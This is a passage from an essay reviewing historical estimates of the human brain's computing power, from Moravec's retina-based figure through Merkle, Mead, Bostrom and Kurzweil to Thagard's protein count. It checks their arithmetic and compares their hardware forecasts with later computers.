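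Even with the right ratio, the retina may not be typical of the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Whole Brain Emulation*, pointed out that the retina is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He also objected to comparing volumes, preferred a brain-to-retina factor of 1,000 to 10,000 based on neuron counts, and concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This is a slip, because a smaller factor gives a smaller total, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

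Sandberg's own rough estimate was higher. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons, with each column connected to 1 percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second per link and one instruction per spike, the brain would need 10^16 instructions per second.

Moravec replied that such counts are a poor guide because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation. He defended using volume as the measure on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favour the most computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 small ones.

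This explains why neuron counts can mislead, but it doesn't show that all nervous tissue computes equally densely. Moravec accepted that the retina is unusual and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare that structure with. The retina must be thin and transparent because light has to pass through it to reach the receptors. Evolution may have packed more computation into the retina because of this constraint, which would make his estimate for the whole brain too high. Or the rest of the brain, free of the constraint, may have evolved better designs, which would make his estimate too low.

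In *Ripples and Puddles*, a 2000 Edge essay, Moravec argued that all the brain's neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. That would be a reason to scale from retina to brain by neuron count, as the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle did in *Brain limits* with his own retina calculation. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

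Moravec had a stronger answer to Paul Hughes, another commentator, who thought that computation inside neurons might raise the estimate by at least two orders of magnitude. Moravec had compared a program's output with the output of the whole retina, so his estimate already included any computation inside its cells. This answer holds only if the retina does nothing beyond the edge and motion detection that the programs reproduce. Newer models of the retina point to higher figures, and Carlsmith, in his review for Open Philanthropy, gives retina-based estimates less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

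### Deep Blue

Moravec checked his estimate against the May 1997 match in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on specialised chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2×10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS, to match Deep Blue's speed. This is roughly one thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS Moravec had estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, perhaps the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he concluded that the match supported his estimate.

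The check is weak because nobody has measured that efficiency. It would have been about one third with Moravec's 1988 total and about one in 3,000 with Sandberg's 10^16, and neither figure is obviously wrong. The match is evidence only against totals around or below 3 million MIPS, such as the two lowest in the table, because Kasparov would then have needed his entire brain or more to equal the machine. Even that holds only if he and Deep Blue need similar amounts of computing to play equally well. Deep Blue won by searching vast numbers of positions, which people don't do, so its speed may be a poor guide to how much computation Kasparov's brain performed.

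### The forecast for the 2020s

The fastest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million MIPS within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000.

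Personal computers then ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so they had to become about a million times faster to reach 100 million MIPS, which takes 20 doublings. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the war and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s Moravec thought it was doubling every year. Twenty more doublings would take until about 2018 at one a year, 2028 at one every 18 months and 2038 at one every two years. He predicted that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s, and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

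Moravec expected the software to arrive at about the same time as the hardware because he thought AI had advanced only as fast as the computers it ran on. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 the budget for each research project shrank as quickly as computers became cheaper, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. When programs got more computing power in the 1990s, robots began to drive across country and computers began to recognise speech.

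The economist Robin Hanson, also in the peer commentary, replied that Moravec had picked his examples from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knows, where faster machines might not help. Hanson also asked whether the field would progress faster if it fired most of its researchers and gave supercomputers to the rest.

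In response, Moravec used a simple model to compare two ways of spending the same budget. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would each have 100 million MIPS by year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers would each have it by year 14, but he thought ten people couldn't do enough trial and error in that time. He still believed that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time, but he accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly had vastly more of it.

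The hardware forecast has held up fairly well. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Nvidia's V100 reached Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second in 2017, though it was a chip for data centres, not home computers.

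## Synapse counts and energy budgets in engineering and transhumanist writing, 1986–1998

While Moravec was scaling up from the retina, other writers returned to von Neumann's method of counting the brain's parts, but counted synapses instead of neurons. Few were neuroscientists. Some wanted to know what nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom, would make possible. Others designed chips or were transhumanists, who hope technology will let people exceed their biological limits.

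K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology widely known, compared brains with machines by signal speed rather than by number of operations. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second and electronic signals about a million times faster, so Drexler expected an electronic device with the brain's structure to think about a million times faster than a person. He imagined it as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that used 15 megawatts, a million times the power he assumed a brain uses. This comparison gives an estimate of how fast a copy of the brain might run, but not of how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to match the original.

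### Merkle's three calculations

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, estimated the brain's computing power in three ways in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He posted the article to the online discussion group sci.nanotech in June 1989, and the nanotechnology newsletter *Foresight Update* printed it that August.

In the first calculation, Merkle assumed that the brain has 10^15 synapses, each receiving about 10 impulses per second, which gives 10^16 synaptic operations per second.

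For the second, he scaled up from the retina, as Moravec had. Each ganglion cell compares the light at one point with the light around it. Merkle assumed that this takes about 100 additions and that the cell does it 100 times per second:

- 100 additions × 100 per second × 1 million cells = 10^10 additions per second for the retina
- The retina has about 10^8 nerve cells and the brain 10^10 to 10^12, so the brain is 100 to 10,000 times larger
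- 10^10 × 100 to 10,000 = 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second for the brain

Merkle noted that this agreed well with Moravec's estimate of 10^13, though the two estimates agree because two differences between them cancel out. Merkle's figure for the retina is ten times Moravec's, because Moravec assumed that each cell signals only ten times per second. Merkle's scaling factor, based on 10^11 neurons in the brain, is 1,000, a tenth of Moravec's.

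The third calculation, from energy, was new. Many long axons have a fatty coating called myelin, with a gap about every millimetre. A spike jumps from one gap, or node of Ranvier, to the next. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell must then recharge like a capacitor. Merkle calculated how many jumps the brain can afford:

- The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle rounded this down to 10 because much of the energy does no useful computing.
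- Nerve membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so a small node of 30 square micrometres has 3×10^-13 farads. The coated millimetre beyond it adds about twice as much, for a total of 9×10^-13 farads.
- The voltage driving sodium into the cell is about 0.11 volts. The energy in a capacitor is half the capacitance times the voltage squared, or about 5×10^-15 joules per jump.
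- 10 watts ÷ 5×10^-15 joules = 2×10^15 jumps per second

Merkle deliberately chose small nodes so that any error would overstate the brain's power. Thicker fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy. The resulting limit is specific to nerve fibres, whereas the limit from Landauer's principle would apply to any hardware.

To convert jumps into synaptic operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which textbooks didn't give. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse takes about a millisecond, so the signal can pass through at most 100 of them in a row, and it travels about 100 millimetres from the eye to the back of the brain. That makes about one synapse per millimetre, which is about the length of a jump, so Merkle counted each jump as one synaptic operation.

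This conversion is much less certain than the physics before it. A signal could pass through at most one hundred synapses in the time available. If it passed through only ten, each synaptic operation would require ten jumps, and the total would fall to 2×10^14. Merkle followed a single path through the brain, but axons branch, and one spike can reach thousands of synapses. Counting the branches would raise the total, perhaps by more than the lower synapse count would reduce it.

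Merkle described 2×10^15 as only slightly smaller than the 10^16 from his synapse count, but spread over 10^15 synapses, it allows each two impulses per second instead of ten. Lennie's far more detailed energy calculation of 2003 gave a similar limit. Some of this agreement must be luck, given how Merkle got from jumps to synapses, but his own energy figures already gave reason to doubt the 10 Hz in his first calculation.

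Ralph Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power was between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. His estimates based on the retina were the lowest, which didn't surprise him. He thought an addition was a more powerful operation than a single synaptic event, so the brain would perform fewer additions.

### A billion people on a desk

Merkle wanted the number in order to show how far computers built with nanotechnology would surpass the brain. He expected a mature nanotechnology to produce a desktop computer that performed 10^25 gate operations per second (gates are the simple logic circuits that make up a chip). Dividing that figure by the brain estimates of 10^16 and 10^13 gives the abilities of a billion to a trillion people, provided someone writes the software. A tenfold error hardly mattered for that purpose.

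Thomas Donaldson, who discussed the paper with Merkle on a cryonics mailing list, agreed that a factor of ten was trivial and asked what the estimate was good for. He argued that people would still need software and would need to know how to connect the gates. He also argued that a computer designed for one problem will outperform, on that problem, a computer of similar complexity designed for another, and that general measures of speed are therefore close to meaningless.

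In *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits*, Merkle (1989) accepted the points about software and design but thought people would solve both problems. At worst, they could scan a brain with molecular precision, work out what each small part does, and connect artificial versions in the same pattern without understanding the whole. He replied to Donaldson's point about specialised machines that the brain shows what a device of a given complexity can achieve. A device with a million times the brain's raw capacity, designed for a task that brains already do, should do it a million times faster. He thought people should consider in advance who would choose these machines' tasks.

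If engineers get the software by copying the brain part by part, as Merkle proposes, the estimate has to measure the computing power needed to simulate each part, and one operation per synaptic event may be too little for that. The comparison with gates has a similar problem, because a gate handles only one or two bits and even adding two numbers takes many gate operations. If one synaptic operation is worth 1,000 gate operations, Merkle's desktop computer has the computing power of a million to a billion people.

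### Mead and the cost of an operation

Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, also combined a synapse count with an energy budget, but he wanted to show that engineers were building computers the wrong way. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he estimated that the brain has about 10^16 synapses, each receiving ten pulses per second, and gave the total as 10^16 "complex operations" per second, although those inputs give 10^17.

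The rest of Mead's argument depends on the lower total, 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, on a few watts, the brain spends about 10^-16 joules per operation. A microprocessor of the time performed about 10 million operations per second on 1 watt, or 10^-7 joules per operation, so the brain was a billion times more efficient. Mead thought chips could improve by another factor of about 100 before reaching fundamental limits. A digital machine that matched the brain would then need 10^16 × 10^-9 joules per second, or 10 megawatts. Since these calculations use the lower total, the error is probably in the number of synapses. With 10^15 synapses, the usual upper figure and the one Merkle used, the multiplication gives 10^16.

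Mead observed that switching a single transistor in a digital chip took only about a millionth of the energy of a complete operation. He attributed a factor of 100 in this gap to the wires, which take far more charge than the transistors they connect, and a factor of 10,000 to the number of transistors that switch in each operation. He did not think nerve cells had better components, because their membranes control current with large populations of molecular channels, much as a transistor does with large numbers of electrons.

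His remedy was what he called neuromorphic systems, circuits that use the physics of their components to compute directly. Misha Mahowald had built a silicon retina on this principle. Each point on the chip connects through resistors to six neighbours, and the current spreading through the resistors produces a weighted average of the light nearby. An amplifier then subtracts that average from the light at the point itself. Merkle had counted this comparison as 100 additions, but the chip executes no additions as separate steps. A count of operations per second can therefore measure how much work a digital computer would have to do to replace a piece of nervous tissue, but it is a poor guide to the size or power consumption of the best replacement.

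Stanford University's *Our Technology*, a page about later neuromorphic chips, credits Mead with correctly predicting that one computer instruction would cost ten million times as much energy as one synaptic event in the brain. This claim is hard to reconcile with the efficiency of graphics chips. Nvidia's V100 uses about 300 watts for 10^14 FLOP/s, or 3×10^-12 joules per FLOP. That is about 300 times less energy than the limit Mead foresaw, and only 30,000 times more than his figure for the brain.

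His figure for the brain was also too favourable. If the brain runs on 20 watts and has the 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second that Carlsmith thought likely, each event uses between 2×10^-14 and 2×10^-12 joules. The V100 then uses between 1.5 and 150 times as much energy per FLOP as the brain uses per event. A FLOP may accomplish less than a synaptic event, so the brain could still be much more efficient, but a ten-million-fold gap depends on assuming a very high rate of synaptic events and very low power consumption.

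Mead still thinks digital chips waste most of their energy on moving data. In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), he puts the loss at a factor of more than 1,000, up from the factor of 100 he gave in 1990.

### The same multiplication from 10^14 to 10^20

By the late 1990s anyone with a textbook could make a synapse-count estimate, and the results had spread over six orders of magnitude.

In *The Future of Computers* (1996), a fact article for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, Freitas assumed 10^10 neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 10 Hz. At one bit per spike, this gives 10^14 bits per second. Dividing by 64 to convert bits to 64-bit words gives roughly a teraflop, and by that measure the fastest supercomputer of 1997 already equalled a brain. The conversion strongly favours the computer, though, because it assumes that a single FLOP can process 64 spikes.

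Eugene Leitl's estimate is at the other extreme. In *UPLOAD: advocatus diaboli*, a January 1997 post to the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, he estimated what it would take to run a copy of a human mind on the hardware of the day. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and 100 operations to update each synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, for a total of 10^20 operations per second. He reckoned that this would require 10^12 personal computers, and that a single one would take about 32,000 years to simulate one second of thought. The memory chips alone would weigh 50 tons and use 100 megawatts.

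The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate falls between these two. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, an average frequency of 100 Hz and 5 bits per signal. Counting each bit as one operation, he gave the result as 10^17 operations per second, although the inputs give 2.5×10^17. Without the factor of 5 for bits, his figures imply 5×10^16 synaptic operations per second.

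| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes or updates per synapse per second | Bits or operations for each | Product per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^17 (he gives 10^16) |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1 | 10^14 |
| Leitl, 1997 | 10^15 | 1,000 | 100 | 10^20 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5×10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5×10^17 (he gives 10^17) |

Leitl's total is a million times Freitas's because he used 100 times as many synapses, 100 times as many events at each and 100 times as many operations per event. Bostrom's total is 2,500 times Freitas's, from factors of 50, 10 and 5 for the same three quantities. All five calculations treat the brain as a network in which the computing happens when signals cross synapses, so these differences don't reflect a disagreement about how the brain works. If Merkle, Mead, Freitas and Bostrom had all used 10^14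 to 10^15 synapses and Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 Hz, and had counted each spike once, their estimates would all have been between 10^13 and 10^15. Leitl's estimate wouldn't change with the firing rate, since his computer updates silent synapses too.

The method has lasted because it is easy to repeat. A 1999 post to the Extropians list, *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, gives Bostrom's inputs and rounded total in four sentences. Chip designers have also kept using the method. The University of Manchester's *A real-time simulation of the human brain* multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10,000 inputs and a few tens of hertz to get about 10^16 connections per second, as a target for a machine that would model the brain at that level.

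### Bostrom's forecast

Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, might arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to work out when hardware would stop being the obstacle.

Bostrom regarded 10^17 operations per second as an upper bound, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. For the lower bound he used Moravec's 10^14, which was based on the retina. He defended the retina as a guide to the cortex, seeing no reason to expect it to be more redundant. Detecting edges is a simpler task than thinking, and evolution has probably optimised it more thoroughly.

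Bostrom saw a problem with relying on Moravec's efficient programs for groups of neurons. If programmers had to build a whole brain neuron by neuron before they could learn to write such programs, the first machine would need computing power close to the upper bound, and the programs would come too late to make it arrive sooner.

Bostrom also considered the objection that his upper bound was too low because whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. A simulation with steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10 would need ten times as much computing. He did not raise his figure because he thought his other estimates were too high. His firing rate was indeed too high, and at 1 Hz his upper bound falls to 2.5×10^15. A tenfold increase would delay the hardware by only three to five years.

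The high firing rate also led him to dismiss memory as a constraint. At 100 signals per second and about one byte of storage per synapse, a computer fast enough to match the brain, with the usual ratio of memory to speed, would have plenty of memory to spare. At 1 signal per second, most of that surplus would disappear.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5×10^12 operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months, and expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and his upper bound between 2015 and 2024. The dates for the upper bound fit his unrounded figure of 2.5×10^17, which takes about 17.4 doublings to reach. The rounded figure, 10^17, takes only 16 and would give the end of 2013 or 2021.

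Both forecasts came true on time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10^14 operations per second. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, at about 4×10^17 FLOP/s, had passed even the unrounded upper bound. The forecasts were robust because hardware was improving fast enough to cross the 2,500-fold gap between his bounds in only 11 to 17 years.

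The software was harder to date. Bostrom hoped that researchers could copy the brain's basic learning rules and let the network organise itself. He cited experiments in which one area of an animal's cortex took over the work of another, which suggested that evolution had not wired in each ability separately. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in about fifteen years, or by 2012. In March 2008 he added that he had meant only to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he thought was less than 50 percent likely.

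## Kurzweil's figures and his singularity forecasts, 1999–2024

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for text and speech recognition systems, brought brain compute estimates to a much larger audience. He used them to predict when a $1,000 computer would match a brain and when the Singularity would arrive, by which he means the point when he expects people to merge with AI and vastly expand their intelligence. Since 2005 he has kept the Singularity at 2045, while his figure for the brain has fallen from 10^16 calculations per second to 10^14.

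### A synapse count in 1999

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. This gives a total of 2×10^16 calculations per second. He made the same calculation in an essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. He considered the result conservatively high because other estimates were between 10 and 1,000 times lower.

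Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second per connection is too high because it assumes that neurons fire as fast as they can. It comes from a reset time of five milliseconds, which von Neumann also used in 1948. At the 0.1 to 1 Hz that Carlsmith thought typical, 10^14 connections would handle only 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second. However, Kurzweil's 1,000 connections per neuron is at the bottom of the textbook range, and using 10,000 would raise the estimate tenfold.

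### Functional estimates in 2005

By *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil preferred functional estimates. He compared them to an artificial pancreas, which can control a patient's insulin without simulating every cell of the organ. He scaled up from three parts of the nervous system:

- **The retina.** Kurzweil took Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second and counted only the fifth of the retina's thickness that processes images, which he put at 0.02 grams. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much, which gives 7.5×10^13, or about 10^14.
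- **Hearing.** The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that locates a sound from the tiny difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Watts estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil put the brain regions responsible at 0.1 percent or more of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by 1,000 and got 10^14.
- **The cerebellum.** A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in this region, which helps to coordinate movement, needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons that makes 10^15.

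Kurzweil argued that the agreement between these results supported the method. But he scaled the retina by weight and the other two by number of neurons. If he had used neuron counts throughout, the retina would have given about 10^12, and the three results would have differed by a factor of 1,000. His figure for the retina's weight is also doubtful. At the retina's actual area of about 11 square centimetres, the layer he counted would weigh about 0.11 grams, and the retina-based total would fall to 1.4×10^13.

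The other two calculations also have problems. If the hearing regions hold 1 percent of the brain's neurons instead of 0.1 percent, Watts's figure implies a total of 10^13. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny cells with only a few inputs, so a cortical neuron with thousands of synapses may take far more computation to simulate. None of the three programs does anything like reasoning or language. Kurzweil also disclosed that he advised Watts's company and had invested in Moravec's.

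He then raised the range of 10^14 to 10^15 to a working figure of 10^16, to be conservative. He thought a functional simulation would be enough to reproduce human intelligence, but that copying a particular person's memories and personality might require modeling every neuron and synapse. He estimated the computation for that separately, from a count of synapses. With 10^14 connections and a five-millisecond reset time, the brain could have 2×10^16 synaptic events per second, which he rounded to 10^16. Models of single neurons suggested that each event takes up to 1,000 calculations, for a total of 10^19.

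Kurzweil called 10^19 calculations per second an upper bound, and most of the neuron models he had reviewed used far fewer than 1,000 calculations per event. At 0.1 to 1 Hz, even 1,000 calculations per event would give only 10^16 to 10^17 per second. The figure would be too low if, as the philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002, molecules inside neurons also compute.

### Pattern recognizers in 2012

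The next estimate, in Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012), depends on his own theory of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. He thinks it consists of about 300 million pattern recognizers arranged in a hierarchy. Low-level ones detect features such as the crossbar of a capital A, and higher ones detect letters, words and eventually qualities such as humour. He estimates from his experience with similar software that simulating one recognizer for one cycle takes 3,000 calculations. At 100 cycles per second, simulating all of them takes 9×10^13 calculations per second, or about 10^14.

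Kurzweil noted that this matched Moravec's estimate and the low end of his own 2005 range. The match is weak evidence because nobody had shown that a recognizer using 3,000 calculations per cycle could do what a piece of neocortex does. Moravec and Watts, by contrast, had programs that did roughly the same job as a piece of the nervous system.

| Year | Calculation | Product per second | Figure he gave |
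|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10^14 connections × 200 | 2×10^16 | 2×10^16 |
| 2005, retina | 10^9 × 75,000 | 7.5×10^13 | 10^14 |
| 2005, hearing | 10^11 × 1,000 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| 2005, cerebellum | 10^4 × 10^11 neurons | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 2005, a particular person | 2×10^16 events × 1,000 | 2×10^19 | 10^19 |
| 2012 | 3×10^8 recognizers × 100 × 3,000 | 9×10^13 | 10^14 |

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), his figure for the brain is again 10^14.

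His estimates of memory fell even further. In 1999 he allowed about 10 bits for each of 10^14 connections, or 10^15 bits. In 2005 he instead counted "chunks" of knowledge, such as chess positions or medical concepts. An expert masters about 100,000 chunks, which he assumed to be 1 percent of everything a person knows. At a million bits per chunk, the total is 10^13 bits. In 2012 he allowed each recognizer 72 bytes to store its connections and their weights, or about 20 billion bytes (1.7×10^11 bits) in all. That is less than 0.002 bits per synapse, far below the 0.25 bits at the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's range. It could be right only if the brain stores its patterns with enormous redundancy, which Kurzweil believes it does.

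In his foreword to the 2012 edition of von Neumann's book, Kurzweil used the same theory to dispute von Neumann's estimate of 2.8×10^20 bits. He thought that von Neumann's figure of 14 inputs per neuron per second was too low by a factor of at least 1,000, but that the total was still far too high because people forget nearly everything. Someone recalling a recent walk, for example, probably can't describe the fifth person they passed. He argued that people retain a sequence of high-level patterns rather than anything like a video recording.

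### From a brain to a date

Kurzweil's forecasts start from the number of calculations per second that $1,000 can buy. According to his 1999 book, this number doubled every three years in the first half of the 20th century, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. He attributes the acceleration to his law of accelerating returns, by which each generation of technology helps engineers design the next. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* suggests that he chose examples that fit, since plenty of technologies have not followed this law.

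In 1997, $2,000 of specialised neural network chips could perform about 2×10^9 connection calculations per second. Twenty-three annual doublings would bring this to 1.7×10^16 by 2020, close to Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Reaching that speed for $1,000, his usual benchmark, would take one more year. He expected an ordinary personal computer to reach it in 2025. With annual doubling after 2020, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand human brains by 2030, of all the brains in the United States by 2048, and of a trillion brains by 2060.

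The 2005 book adds the world's spending on computers to get a date for the Singularity:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second, or ten brains at 10^16 each.
- The world spends $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. One year's new machines therefore perform 10^26 calculations per second, as many as ten billion human brains.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10^26, and one year's new machines perform 10^35, a billion times as many as all human brains.

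Kurzweil chose the last of these as the Singularity, which gave him the date 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs his argument, describes it as largely an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much computing would greatly disrupt society. The guess matters because the arithmetic does not justify choosing a billion times human capacity over parity, which the same forecast puts in the early 2030s.

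### How much an error matters

Kurzweil argued that his forecast did not depend on getting the brain figure right. If the brain needs ten times as much computing as he thought, hardware has to double another 3.3 times (the base-2 logarithm of ten). The delay is that number multiplied by the doubling time:

| Brain figure too low by a factor of | Doubling every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 24 months |
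|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 | 17 years | 22 years | 33 years |

Kurzweil himself estimated shorter delays, eight years for a factor of 1,000 and 21 years for a factor of a billion, because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. The last row shows the gap between his estimates of 10^14 for a functional simulation and 10^19 for a simulation of a particular person, so the choice between them can still change the date by decades.

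The forecast is much more sensitive to the doubling time. Going from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 requires 30 doublings in 13 years, or about one every five months. At one doubling every 16 months, the same increase would take 40 years.

### What $1,000 bought

Kurzweil's timing for supercomputers was roughly right. In 1999 he predicted that they would reach 2×10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and in 2005 that they would reach 10^16 in the early 2010s. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011.

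In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025, or by around 2020 with specialised chips and the spare capacity of other people's computers on the internet. In his 2012 foreword he still expected this early in the 2020s. In 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card cost $699 and performed about 3×10^13 FLOP/s. At that price, $1,000 bought about 4×10^13 FLOP/s, not counting the cost of the rest of the computer, which was less than 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure. Using less precise arithmetic would narrow the gap by about a factor of ten, but not close it.

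Kurzweil's own data also show a shortfall. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that price-performance was doubling about every 16 months. His 2005 forecast that personal computers would go from 10^9 to 10^16 in twenty years required a doubling every ten months.

Kurzweil has given two figures for how much computing a dollar buys on the latest hardware. On the radio programme Science Friday, he said 135 billion calculations per second, or 1.35×10^14 for $1,000. In the Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he said half a trillion, or 5×10^14 for $1,000. Both times he described the improvement since 1939 as 75 quadrillion-fold, which fits only the higher figure.

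Either figure exceeds 10^14, his current estimate for the brain, so by that standard $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing power by 2024. But in *About The Author*, a self-interview about his 2012 book, he had expected personal computers to reach 10^14 well before 2020. By his older standard of 10^16, the hardware was still 20 to 74 times too slow. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 16 months, $1,000 would buy between 4×10^14 and 1.4×10^15 in 2026, and 10^16 between about 2030 and 2032.

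The answer for 2026 also depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5080, which went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6×10^13 ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s, or up to 1.8×10^15 operations per second on four-bit numbers. The 32-bit figure is below even the 10^14 estimate, while the four-bit figure is 18 times that estimate. The four-bit figure may be the fairer comparison if a synapse stores no more than about five bits.

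Hardware is further behind Kurzweil's schedule for the Singularity than for a single brain. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 16 months from its 2024 level of 5×10^14, it will not reach 10^26 until about 2074. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the world was on schedule for 2045. To meet his 2005 hardware forecast, price-performance would now have to double about every seven months.

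### The software objection

Kurzweil acknowledged in Edge's *The Singularity* that many observers accepted his hardware forecast and that the software was more controversial. In 2005 he expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware, and he repeated a prediction from his 1999 book that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, made the objection in his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*. He argued that hardware improves exponentially but software does not, that large programs are brittle, and that bloated code uses up much of the extra speed. In his view, Kurzweil and like-minded writers simply assumed that someone would work out the software in time.

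Kurzweil replied in 2005 that large programs, such as those that land aircraft, can be reliable, and that software does improve exponentially. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training on the user's voice. In 2000, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years. That estimate supports much of Lanier's point, because over 24 years productivity would rise 16-fold, while hardware that doubled every year would improve 16 million-fold.

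His evidence on algorithms is stronger. *About The Author* cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel's example of a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the planning problem was already well defined and a slow program could solve it, whereas nobody had a program for human intelligence that needed only speeding up.

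Kurzweil answered that researchers could find the program by studying the brain. They already had working models of several dozen regions, and brain scanners were improving exponentially. He also argued that the brain's design could not be impossibly complex, because the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. This limits how long a description of the newborn brain's design has to be, but a short description can still be very hard to find. An adult brain also holds what it has learned, which Kurzweil put at 10^18 bits in his most detailed estimate, about a billion times the size of the compressed genome.

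By 2024 Kurzweil could point to large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which passed bar exams and wrote computer code. Their developers had trained artificial neural networks, a method he had also long championed, on enormous amounts of text, rather than copying the brain region by region as he proposed in his reply to Lanier. They used data centres that cost far more than $1,000, so their work did not depend on when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has.

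## Estimates that count proteins, microtubules and dendrites, 2002–2015

Most of the estimates so far treat a neuron as a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and sometimes fires. Between 2002 and 2015, a philosopher, a physicist and a deep learning researcher each argued that most of the computation happens inside the cell, where these estimates don't count it. Their totals run from 10^21 to 10^28 operations per second and make up most of the upper end of the published range. The philosopher and the deep learning researcher were both responding to Kurzweil, and concluded that his dates for human-level machines were much too early.

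### Proteins as processors

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), Thagard argued that models of the mind wrongly ignore the brain's chemistry. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, of about 10,000 kinds. Many work as switches that turn on or off when the cell attaches a small group of atoms to them, and a single enzyme can activate hundreds of other molecules. Marcelo Magnasco had proved in 1997 that chemical reactions can carry out any computation a digital computer can, and the biologist Dennis Bray had described how proteins act as computing elements in living cells.

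Nor are synapses the only connections between neurons. Hormones travel through the blood and change how readily distant neurons fire, and small molecules such as nitric oxide spread directly to neighbouring cells. Thagard combined the two points into an alternative to Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2×10^16:

- 1 billion proteins per neuron × 100 billion neurons = 10^17 processors
- 10^17 processors × 1 million connections = 10^23 calculations per second

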